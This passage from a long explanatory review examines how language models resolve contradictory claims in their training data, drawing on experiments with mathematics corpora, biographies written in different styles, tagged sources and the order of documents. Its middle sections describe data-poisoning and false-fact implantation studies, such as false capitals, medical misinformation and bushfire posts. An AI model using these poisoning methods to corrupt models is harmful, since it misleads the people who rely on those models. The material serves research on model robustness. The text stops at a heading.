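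*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a weaker argument that doesn't require perfect training. If a base model gives its favoured answer a probability of 70% on each of a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, taking a little probability away from the favoured answer on all of them would lower the loss. Training should make such a simple improvement. The argument concerns averages over many questions, so a model could still be too sure of Maubert's birthplace and not sure enough of another chemist's, with the two errors cancelling out.

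A small model has too few parameters to store every fact separately, so it gives some probability to answers that no document contains. In a control experiment for *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, models learned arithmetic from a corpus with no false rule. The researcher then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong one that an error generator could have produced. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 99.7% of the probability in this comparison, but one with 3.5 million gave it only 64.1%.

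Izzo compared the predictions of the Pythia models, whose training data is openly available, with the actual next-token frequencies in that data. The match generally improved with size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. He also tested a suspected bottleneck, the final layer, which computes the logits for the whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers (2,560 in one Pythia model) and so can express only some sets of probabilities. When Izzo fitted such lists directly to the corpus frequencies, without a network computing them, the resulting probabilities matched far better than those of any of the trained models. The final layer therefore did not explain most of the gap between predictions and frequencies, at least for the roughly 84,000 contexts he tested.

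The number of exposures also matters. Many of the worst mismatches were in contexts that occur only once or twice in the corpus, where the ideal is to repeat exactly what followed, but the models spread their probability over many plausible words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a similar order of learning, in which a model first learns how common each word is overall and only later, and incompletely, which words follow which contexts. This suggests that for an obscure chemist, the model's probabilities may reflect how often French cities appear in general more than what a few documents say about her.

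When a context has several continuations in the training data, a model that sees it often enough can match their frequencies very closely. One fragment of formatting code occurs about 5.4 million times in the Pythia corpus, and its continuations have an entropy of 0.52 nats, a little less than the 0.611 of the Lyon and Geneva split. The largest model's probabilities differed from the true frequencies by about one percentage point in total. But even among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the match was much worse where the continuations were more varied. The poorly matched examples that Izzo lists, such as a line of program code just before the programmer names a variable, have hundreds of possible continuations, so we can infer little from them about a context split between two cities.

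A model also generalizes across facts, because it stores them all in the same parameters. What it has learned about other people with French names could raise the probability it gives to Lyon for Maubert, whatever the documents about her contain. It may also generalize what it has learned about sources. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues trained small models on equations by invented authors, some of them mostly right and others mostly wrong. They then introduced new authors whose work the model had seen for only some of the operations. On the remaining operations, the model gave the correct result a higher probability for authors who had been reliable on the operations it had seen. It did so consistently only if the training data contained a group of authors who were reliable on every operation. The model could not have got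 these probabilities by counting documents, since it had seen no examples of those authors using those operations.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar effect in Alpaca, an assistant model. After further training on true answers to some questions about common misconceptions, Alpaca answered 74% of other, unrelated questions truthfully, up from 39%, as judged by another model. Human judges saw a smaller rise, from 32% to 58%. Some of the gain may come from simply learning to answer "no", which is often right because many of these questions rest on a false assumption.

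Finally, the loss applies to strings of text, and one answer can have several spellings. Suppose 40 documents give Maubert's birthplace as Lyon and 60 give it as Geneva, with 20 each using the spellings "Geneva", "Genève" and "Genf". If each spelling begins with a different token, greedy decoding produces Lyon, although most of the documents name Geneva. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *Surface Form Competition* with the example of "computer" and "PC", which split the probability of a single answer.

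*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which the problem can be ignored. In a multiple-choice test that offers only "Lyon" and "Geneva", other spellings can't change the winner if their combined probability is smaller than the gap between the two highest choices. In the 40/60 case, the other spellings have 0.4 and the gap is 0.2, so they could change the winner. With 70 documents for Lyon and 10 for each spelling of Geneva, the other spellings would have 0.2 and the gap would be 0.6, so Lyon would still win. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid the problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning before counting them, as is done when calculating semantic entropy. This would give Geneva all 60% in the 40/60 case.

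## Experiments that put right and wrong answers in the same corpus

Some researchers write contradictory documents themselves, so that they know exactly how the training text is divided between right and wrong answers. Krestnikov (2026) did this with mathematics problems in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*. He later revised the preprint as *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, adding control experiments and withdrawing several of his original claims.

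### A corpus that solves every problem twice

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong solution. Krestnikov trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, from scratch on this text. The models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters and processed text one character at a time. They had no other training data, so they could not have learned elsewhere which solutions were right.

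The wrong solutions contained either random or coherent errors. The correct simplification of 3(2x + 5) − 4x, for instance, is 2x + 15. A random error is a plausible mistake in one step, which might give 2x + 11, and the next problem contains an unrelated mistake. A coherent error applies one wrong rule to every problem of the same type. If the rule is to multiply only the first term inside the brackets, this problem gives 2x + 5. Half of the solutions are wrong in either case, but only the coherent errors have a pattern that a model could learn.

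### Why one wrong answer is not enough for a comparison

The simplest test presents a problem with one correct and one wrong solution and checks which solution the model assigns a higher probability. The preference score, which Krestnikov calls pair accuracy, is the percentage of problems on which the correct solution gets the higher probability.

This score is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model has no overall preference for correct solutions, and gives half of its probability to the correct solution and half to wrong ones. If there are ten equally likely wrong solutions, each gets 5%. The correct solution, at 50%, is more likely than any one of them, so the preference score is 100%. When the correct solution is compared with a single wrong one, it has 91% of their combined probability. With n equally likely errors, that share is n/(n + 1).

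Krestnikov's revised preprint therefore uses the aggregate share, which compares the correct solution with every wrong one that his error generator could have produced for the problem:

aggregate share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)]

A model that matched the frequencies in the corpus would score 50%, whether it memorized the exact mistake it was trained on or spread the same total probability over several similar mistakes.

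With random errors, the 86-million-parameter models had an aggregate share of 59.0%. Two pairwise measures gave higher figures for the same models, 77.6% on one and 87.4% on the other, the preference score. Measured as the distance above 50%, the pairwise figures exaggerated the advantage of the correct solutions by a factor of three to four. The aggregate share was 59.4% on a second corpus, where each problem appeared once, with either a correct or a wrong solution.

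The two kinds of measure disagreed even more in small models. At 3.5 million parameters, the preference score was about 72%, but the aggregate share was only 18.6%. Models of this size spread probability over wrong solutions even after training on a corpus that contains none, so the low share doesn't mean that they preferred errors. The share rose with size, to 31.6% at 12 million parameters and 44.1% at 26 million, and exceeded 50% only in the largest models.

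By contrast, coherent errors, which follow a single false rule, did about as well as correct solutions when both appeared equally often. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%, and on the second corpus it was 49.3% to 49.9%. The aggregate share was lower, at 43.5% to 48.8%, but it included false solutions that were shorter by about half a character on average. Shorter text tends to have a higher probability because that probability is a product of fewer factors.

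The type of error also affected the solutions the models wrote themselves. Among the 86-million-parameter models, those trained with random errors factored 70.4% of expressions correctly, compared with 38.3% for those trained with coherent errors. For differentiation, the figures were 79.5% and 56.5%. The models trained with random errors solved no multi-step arithmetic problems correctly, although models of this kind usually ranked a correct arithmetic solution above a wrong one, which is easier than producing a correct solution.

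### What makes random errors lose

Krestnikov first attributed the difference to compression. One correct rule accounts for thousands of solutions, while a model has to memorize unrelated mistakes separately, so training should favour the rule. He reasoned that the truth's advantage should then grow steadily as the false system becomes more complicated.

Krestnikov tested this by choosing the wrong rule for each problem at random from a set of rules. As the set grew from one rule to ten, the preference score rose from 46.6% to 88.3%, and the first version of the preprint presented this as support for the theory. The aggregate share, however, was lower with ten rules (38.7%) than with one (47.9%). The extra rules had only divided the false solutions' probability among more alternatives, so the correct solution more easily outscored each one. Krestnikov withdrew the claim. The preference score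 had also correlated with how well ordinary file-compression software could shrink the solutions, but for these corpora the correlation disappeared when he used the aggregate share instead.

A second experiment, which he calls a ladder, used four versions of the false system, each longer to describe than the last, starting with a single rule. In the 86-million-parameter models, the correct solution's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The last three figures are nearly level, contrary to the compression theory. If one coherent falsehood did as well as the truth, the single-rule share would be close to 50%, but it was above 50% at every model size and reached about 63% in the two smallest. Poor arithmetic can't explain this, because it lowers the correct solution's share. Krestnikov reports the single-rule result as an exception to his finding on coherent errors.

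The best-fitting explanation is that a model is more likely to favor a wrong answer when it can predict that answer from the problem. To test this, Krestnikov created wrong answers to multiplication problems by adding one of ten fixed amounts to the correct product. In the learnable version, a single digit determined which amount to add. He trained larger models, based on the Qwen3 design, and tested them on problems they had not seen. With unpredictable errors, the correct answer's aggregate share was 56.8% at 418 million parameters and 54.9% at 474 million. With the learnable rule, it fell below 50%, and this contrast also appeared in models of 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters. When the amount depended on two or three digits, the models learned the rule less well and the share returned to about 50%.

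The models had only partly learned even the one-digit rule. If they had mastered it, the correct answer would have had 50% of the combined probability of that answer and the rule's wrong answer, and if they had learned none of it, about 91%. The measured figures were between 63.8% and 71.8%, so the correct answer was still more likely than the rule's wrong answer. The lower aggregate share might therefore reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a stronger influence from the false rule. The two corpora also contained different problems. For these reasons, Krestnikov presents the result as a measured shift and no longer claims that it establishes compression as the cause.

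Evidence against a coherent falsehood did not help much either. In an experiment from the first version, the false rule for multiplication was a × b = a × (b − 1), which makes 10 × 5 equal 40. Some training problems included an observation that contradicted the rule, such as a report that someone had counted 50 items. Even when half of the problems had such observations, models preferred the correct solution to a new problem only about 49% of the time. The false rule's answer was always too low by a, so a model could learn the discrepancy as another pattern without giving up the rule.

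### From multiplication to birthplaces

Every correct multiplication example helps a model learn a rule that applies to many other problems. No such rule gives Irène Maubert's birthplace, and documents about other chemists provide little evidence of it. The advantage of correct mathematics over scattered mistakes may therefore not extend to isolated facts, because a model can memorize a wrong city as easily as the right one.

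Krestnikov tried to test this by replacing names, places and other entities in Wikipedia paragraphs. When he replaced each entity the same way every time, preference scores were between 45.9% and 48.7%, close to the result for coherent errors in mathematics. He could not interpret the results for random replacements, because paragraphs with one altered entity had an average of 2,764 possible wrong versions, and their small probabilities added up. Even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia text had an aggregate share of only 1.7% to 5.6%, when it should have been near 100%. The measure works when there are few possible errors, as in Krestnikov's equations, but fails when thousands of names could answer a question.

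These findings come from one author's preprint, and the main ones rest on a single family of artificial mathematics problems. The results also varied with architecture. In the tests on unseen problems with random errors, a 413-million-parameter model of the older GPT-2 design had an aggregate share of 51.2%, too close to 50% to show a preference, while a Qwen3 model of almost the same size had 56.8%. Still, the experiments show that equal numbers of right and wrong documents need not produce equal probabilities, and that one repeated falsehood competes more strongly with the right answer than many different ones do.

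### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

Krestnikov also trained his smallest models on unequal mixtures, with each problem appearing once, and found that they followed the majority. With 40% correct solutions and 60% coherent errors, the models ranked the false solution first in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% with a 30/70 mixture and 90% with 20/80. Each correct solution had only one false alternative, so divided errors did not affect these scores.

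Random errors had much less effect, even when there were more of them. In another test, 86-million-parameter models trained on one correct solution and one, two or four different wrong ones for each problem.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct share under frequency matching | Measured aggregate share | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 79.4% |
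| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 76.3% |

When the corpus had four wrong solutions for each correct one, the model gave the errors about 64% of the probability in total. Each problem had about eight possible errors on average, so each error would have had roughly 8% if the model had divided the 64% evenly. Greedy decoding would then choose the correct solution, whereas the same ratio of right to wrong text favours the false answer when the errors agree.

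Preference scores and rankings don't show how much probability a model gives an answer. Suppose a corpus contains 60 documents for a false claim and 40 for a true one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the false claim 60%, while one that collapsed onto the majority might give it 99%. Both would rank the false claim first, so a test of many such claims would score 100% for the false side in either case. The 72% in Krestnikov's 40/60 mixture means that the false solution ranked first in 72% of problems, by an unknown margin, not that the model gave the falsehood a probability of 72%.

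In the first version of the preprint, the false solutions led by an average of 0.009 nats per character at 40/60, 0.019 at 30/70 and 0.033 at 20/80. Under frequency matching, the gap for a whole solution should be the logarithm of the ratio between the two claims, which is 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39 nats for these mixtures. The measured gaps grow in roughly the same proportions. That fits frequency matching, but it would also fit a model that exaggerated every log ratio by a constant factor, as a low temperature does. The false solutions also led by 0.002 nats at 50/50, which makes the match less exact.

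An average share can also hide differences between individual items. Suppose a model gives the correct solution an average of 50% of the probability over 100 problems. It may split the probability evenly on every problem, or it may give all of it to the correct solution on 50 problems and to the wrong one on the other 50. The entropy is one bit per problem in the first case and zero in the second, and only the first model keeps the disagreement about any particular problem. Krestnikov's average of nearly 50% for coherent errors therefore doesn't show by itself that the models matched frequencies problem by problem. In one of his runs the gaps between the two solutions were distributed symmetrically, but both kinds of model could produce that result.

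*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) shows that a test recording only which answer a model ranks first can miss a large change in the model's probabilities. Tian and Rizoiu continued training existing models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and compared them with models trained on true statements in the same positions. After 500 false statements per country, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases. In those 15 cases, the true capital's lead had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. For names of one token each, the true capital went from about 98 million times as probable as the false one to only 1.16 times as probable.

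### Adding contradictions to a trained model

*ConflictBank* studied contradiction on a larger scale by continuing the training of existing models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It mixed text supporting the original facts with text supporting altered ones in ratios of 2:1, 1:1 and 2:3, and compared the results with a run that contained no altered text. Each run used 1.06 billion tokens. The test used four-option multiple-choice questions that the models had been able to answer, and counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

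When a third of the added text was false, the proportion of original answers fell by 41.5% in Llama 2 7B and 37.6% in Mistral 7B. It fell further as the proportion of false text increased. (The paper's list of models has Llama 3 8B instead of Llama 2 7B.)

If every fact had two documents supporting it for each one contradicting it, a model that followed the majority should have kept nearly all of its original answers. But the two-to-one ratio describes the whole mixture, and the paper does not establish that it held for each fact. In the extreme case, a third of the facts could have had only altered documents in the added text, and the rest only original ones. Up to about a third of the answers might then change without the added text contradicting itself on any fact. The losses were somewhat larger than that. They show that mixed training damages recall, but we can't tell from them how a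 model resolves a two-to-one split on a single question.

When the researchers put the original supporting passage in the prompt before each question, the models performed as well as they had before the conflicting training, whatever the mixture. A system that retrieves a reliable document can therefore avoid the damage. But the result doesn't show that the original answers had survived in the parameters, since the models could have copied them from the passage. In a related test, when one of the models received only a passage supporting the altered answer, it gave that answer about 98% of the time.

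### How a little false text can change an answer

Poisoning studies, in which researchers deliberately add false text to training data, seem to contradict the idea that models learn the majority answer. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes an experiment by Alber, Yang and colleagues, who implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The false text made up only 0.001% of the training tokens, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. Another review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that harmful completions increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

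A false claim that makes up one part in 100,000 of a corpus can still be the majority answer to a particular medical question, because most of the corpus has nothing to do with that question. Imagine 10 million documents of equal length, of which 0.001%, or 100, make the same false claim about a drug. If only 50 other documents discuss the point correctly, the false claim has two thirds of the relevant documents. If 10,000 others discuss it correctly, the false claim has about 1%. The poisoning rate for the whole corpus is the same in both cases. A 4.8% rise in harmful text could also come from modest shifts in probability on many questions, without the false answer becoming the most probable one on any of them.

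*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examined naturally occurring documents about unsupported or debunked medical treatments in openly available training corpora and compared them with the answers of models trained on those corpora. In both OLMo and Alpaca, the proportion of documents supporting a false claim predicted the models' false statements better than the number of supporting documents did. Across four assistant models, 85% of answers denied the false claim, 10% supported it and 4% were neutral. The link between documents and answers is only a correlation, and the researchers could not classify a substantial fraction of the documents as supporting or opposing a claim. For one claim about masks and oxygen, most of the matching documents in one corpus were about unrelated matters such as spa treatments.

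The number of false documents can also matter. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B on documents asserting 40 false facts. The measured rate of belief rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500. If the model's answers depended only on these documents, one per fact might have been enough, since none contradicted the false claims. But the model had also learned from its earlier training, and it may have needed repeated exposure to store a new claim at all.

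Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training models on pairs of true and false statements and varied the ratio of true to false. When false statements made up 50% to 100% of the mixture, more than 55% of the answers changed from true to false, often abruptly during training. At 100% the mixture contained no true statements, so the result is a weaker test of competition than one from a 50/50 mixture alone. Many of the true facts had also appeared in the models' earlier training, so the ratio in the new text was not the ratio across all their training data.

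After training on 1,000 false statements for each country whose capital Tian and Rizoiu altered, eight models with between 0.5 billion and 48 billion parameters ranked the false capital above the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. The web must contain far more than 1,000 statements that Paris is the capital of France, so counting statements over a model's whole training history does not explain this result. Recent text evidently had a much greater effect than its share of the total would suggest, and nothing in the new training contradicted the false statements.

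The true capitals had not disappeared, however. In a guessing game with eight city cards, each model answered seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picked the card that best fitted the answers. False training raised the rate at which the rule picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B-Base ranked the false capital first in 99.6% of direct tests, but its answers led to the true capital in 96.1% of games. The game hides some of the effect of false training, because its rule can correct for one wrong answer among the seven. Even so, most of these models could use the old fact in a new kind of question after they had almost stopped stating it directly.

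Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. People posted on Facebook that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, with the posts making up 1.76% of the tokens. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings on the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected training and 1 of 36 after neutral training. Thirteen of those 15 answers were responses to prompts that didn't mention arson. The exact rate is uncertain because the count ranged from 2 to 8 answers out of 12 across the three runs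 with false posts.

Some of those answers repeated the claim about arrests but not the inflated number. In another experiment, the researchers changed the number and the wording separately. Posts that gave the correct figure of 24 but described arrests still led models to claim that people had been arrested for arson. Testing only the number would have missed this, because one false post contains several claims and a model can retain one after losing another.

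## How style, source and order of reading decide which claim is learned

When half the documents give Lyon and half give Geneva, a model may still learn one city more readily because of the documents' style, the sources they cite, or when they appear in training.

### Two versions of a life in two styles

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested the effect of style on 1,000 invented people. They gave each person a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer, then wrote a second version of each life with all five details changed. The two versions always appeared in different styles, such as a newspaper's for one and a novel's for the other. In the published examples, a newspaper-style biography has Olivia Hamilton born in Nanjing in 2012, while a novel-style one begins "Once upon a time" and places her birth in Paris in 1803. The researchers used GPT-4 to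 produce 50 templates for each style and put each version of a life into five of them, which gave every person ten documents.

They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on this text for five epochs, or complete passes through the text. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller collection. To test the result, they wrote pairs of short sentences, with one sentence for each version of a detail. The preference score here is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the first style's version the higher probability. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

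| Preference for the style named first | Birth date | Average of the other four details | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.9% |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6% | 56.5% | 60.7% |
| Scientific report over social media | 76.0% | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 48.3% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
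| Social media over novel | 52.9% | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 74.5% | 55.7% | 59.5% |

The two formal styles beat the two informal ones, with almost no difference within either group. Birth dates account for much of the effect, and the advantage is only 5 to 10 points for the other details.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with sentences in the style of a novel, to check whether the preference arose because the plain test sentences resembled newspaper text. Newspapers still won 64.8% of the pairs, but their score on birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, while their score on majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. The wording of the test evidently affected individual details, although these effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

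The model also learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports when the documents did not contradict each other. In the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with size, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models trained on translated biographies scored 57.2% and 60.1% on the same comparison. All four models favoured good spelling, though Pythia's score was only 53.3%.

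### Agreement with other documents

Li and colleagues propose that models favour text with features that signal agreement with the rest of the training data. Newspapers probably agree with other documents more often than novels do, so a model could learn during pretraining that text in a newspaper's style is more useful for predicting other text. When the model is later trained on two conflicting claims, it would learn more from the one written in that style.

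To test this, the researchers invented two groups of newspaper names, so that the model would have no earlier information about the sources. Each attributed biography began with "According to" and one of these names. For some people, the training text contained one biography from each group and several without a source, and the researchers controlled how many of the unattributed biographies agreed with each group's version. For the remaining people, it contained only the two attributed biographies, so neither version had a majority. A preference between those two versions could only come from what the model had learned about how well each group's newspapers agreed with other documents about other people.

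When the two groups had equal support, the preference scores were close to 50%, and they rose as the support became more unequal. At a ratio of nine to one, the preference for the better-supported group grew during training and levelled off at about the tenth epoch. The model could also learn a less obvious cue. Every biography cited the same invented newspaper, but the volume number was below 1,000 for one group and above 1,000 for the other.

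When the newspaper's name came at the end of the biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups. This fits next-word training. The model predicts the birthplace before it reaches the name, so the name can't help it choose between Lyon and Geneva.

The same method could remove or even reverse the preference for newspapers over novels. When other documents in the fine-tuning data supported the two styles equally, the score fell to about 50%. When nine documents supported the novels for every one that supported the newspapers, the model preferred the novels. The equal-support result helps to rule out the explanation that the model preferred newspapers only because their templates state facts in a form that is easier to learn, since the newspapers should then have kept their advantage.

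All of these experiments used fine-tuning, but the hypothesis is about preferences that models acquire in pretraining. The experiments show that agreement with other documents can create or reverse a preference, but not that it produced the original one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford the corresponding pretraining experiment, and no later pretraining experiment appears to have repeated their comparison of styles. Pham and colleagues reused the method for constructing the biographies, but to study where in a network the conflict arises. They describe Li and colleagues' paper as one of only two notable studies of intra-memory conflict.

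### Learning which sources are reliable

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) provide independent evidence that models can learn a source's reliability, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced most of the names in a set of 4,000 famous people with random strings, or aliases. Some training documents were definitions, such as a statement that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about the aliases, such as one giving xyz's occupation as queen. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.

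After fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on this text, the researchers trained it on definitions of new aliases, without accompanying questions. All the definitions were correct, but some had the reliable tag and others the unreliable one. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training, with no procedure designed for the purpose, had changed how much the model learned from later text. The model's loss was almost identical on the two kinds of definition, so it had apparently memorized both equally well but made less use of those tagged unreliable when answering.

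A model can also learn a source's errors better if the source is usually right. The tags made no difference when the reliable tag was right for only half of the people, but when it was right for 95%, the model learned false definitions with that tag better than true ones with the other tag. In the same way, a model could favour a newspaper's one mistake about Maubert because the newspaper is usually right about chemists.

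The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened when each training step averaged over more documents, although the models' general performance also declined. When the researchers asked directly which person an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new, third tag than on those with the reliable tag, which doesn't fit a simple account of learned reliability. They could not explain this, and in a version that combined the two stages of training, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

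The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify which tag had introduced an alias. With the usual word order, it did no better than chance, so a source's reliability may affect what a model learns without leaving a record of the source that a probe can detect. The probe did succeed when the alias came before the tag.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that the apparent credibility of training documents had little effect on how strongly a model learned a false claim. They taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts by training it on synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, written by another model. Whether the documents were rewritten to cite well-known people and institutions, plausible invented ones, or none at all made almost no difference to the strength of the implanted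 claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken it on some tests, but this rewriting also made many documents more generic. It mattered much more that the documents were consistent with one another and stated the false fact directly.

These findings limit the earlier ones but don't necessarily contradict them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, two sources made conflicting claims about the same person, and the model had seen evidence of which source agreed with other text. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, thousands of new documents all supported one claim, so nothing in the new text contradicted it, even when its source was weak. A source's respected name may also influence the model less than a demonstrated record of agreement with other text.

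Apparent credibility has a clearer effect when the conflicting documents are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models then consistently favour more credible sources, even when they have the option of not answering. The experiment used synthetic documents and a forced choice of answers. It tested how models use text in the prompt, so they may not show the same preference when learning from training data.

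### Labelling documents during pretraining

If models can learn which sources agree with other text, developers might help them by labelling every document with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address before its text, then omits the addresses in a final phase of pretraining so that the model also works without them. Experiments that replaced the addresses with meaningless codes indicate that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Such grouping should make it easier for a model to learn which websites give birthplaces that usually agree with other text. The paper reports faster training and better performance on general tasks, but these results don't establish that labels resolve contradictions.

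*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found a similar gain. Averaged over nine tasks, a model trained with web addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model after 100 billion. Adding educational quality scores or topic labels for documents brought no noticeable improvement. A general quality rating may therefore be a poor substitute for identifying the source, although these tasks did not specifically test conflicting claims.

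Labels can also make a model worse at interpreting short prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied this with artificial languages generated by formal grammars. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but they caught up with models trained without labels when the prompt was longer. Most questions about a birthplace are short and have no label, so a model might learn that news articles give Lyon and reference works give Geneva, yet have trouble inferring which pattern applies to such a question.

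Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that comes closer to measuring what models learn about particular facts. Adding a fixed string to the start of useful documents improved a model's answers about their subjects. The experiment defined usefulness by how often a subject appeared in the documents, not by whether the claims were true. A developer who wants labels to favour true claims must still include evidence of which sources are reliable.

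### When the rival claim comes later

The order of documents doesn't affect the lowest possible loss, but it can affect what a model learns, because later training updates can undo earlier ones. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, measured the effect of order using records of at least 25,000 invented people whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. They trained models with 110 million to 682 million parameters on the same records, with each person's records either in date order or shuffled.

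The models trained in date order were best at the values they had seen most recently and quickly forgot earlier ones. They answered poorly about other years even when every record stated its year. Each epoch started again from the oldest records, and the years the models knew best followed the same order again. Models trained on shuffled, dated records answered well about all the years, even during the first epoch.

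Zhao and Zhu explain this by calculating how much the stated year helps a model predict a value. The benefit is the difference between the lowest possible loss without the year and the lowest possible loss with it, which equals the mutual information between year and value:

R = I(V; Y | identity)

V is the value, Y is the year, and "identity" means that the model already knows the person and the kind of detail. Suppose the earlier half of the records list Maubert as working in Lyon and the later half list her as working in Geneva. In a shuffled mixture, learning to use the year can reduce the best loss from 0.693 nats to zero. In date order, the two cities almost never appear in the same stretch of training text. A run of records from 2005, for example, gives Lyon every time, so the model can predict the city without using the year.

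Order also affected how easily the researchers could replace a fact. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional parameters, and counted the steps until the new value became more probable than the old one. Models trained in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to replace a value or add a new person. Zhao and Zhu estimate the number of steps as:

N ≈ D / (ηA‖g‖₁)

D is the initial difference between the log probabilities of the old and new values, η is the learning rate, g is the initial gradient (the direction and size of the first adjustment), and A is a constant fitted to the data. Among the largest models trained without dates, the date-ordered model had a D 1.10 times as large as the other model's and a gradient 2.40 times as large. The formula therefore predicts that it needs about 46% as many steps. It actually needed 49 steps compared with 118, or 42%. The formula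 was less accurate for the smallest models trained with dates, where it predicts 51% but the measured figure was 73%.

Under this definition of success, an update ends as soon as the new value becomes more probable than the old one, so the old answer may remain almost as likely. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, updated with LoRA, still gave the outdated answer to 9.81% of reworded questions in one test set and 6.80% in another. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) suggests that the old fact may resurface when a prompt resembles the model's original training text.

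Zhao and Zhu also tried a compromise, shuffling older records and keeping recent ones in date order. The resulting model answered accurately about both past and current values. They then gave Gemma-2-9B, an existing Google model, a little more training on records arranged this way. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. Some of that gain must come from seeing the facts again, but a comparison model trained on the same records in random order needed 1.8 times as many steps to replace a fact.

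Later text can also suppress a claim without contradicting it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. Most conflicted with ordinary knowledge, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The training text for each fact either repeated it in two fixed formats or gave 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples.

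In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others, independently varying the form of the original fact and the form of the later training. Surprisingly, the form of the later training mattered much more.

| Training for the original fact | Correct after ten later facts in repeated form | Correct after ten later facts in varied form |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
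| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The model could retain traces of a fact even when it failed to answer questions about it. Over three runs of the twenty-fact sequence with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In those cases, a sentence stating the fact typically kept 69% of the log probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. Some of that gain may reflect familiarity with the form of the sentence.

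A model may also retain some information about when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence. Linear probes could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people not used to train the probes. After 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. The sets concerned different people and did not contradict each other, so the experiment doesn't show that a model uses this signal to choose the newer of two claims.

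### Implanting a claim against existing knowledge

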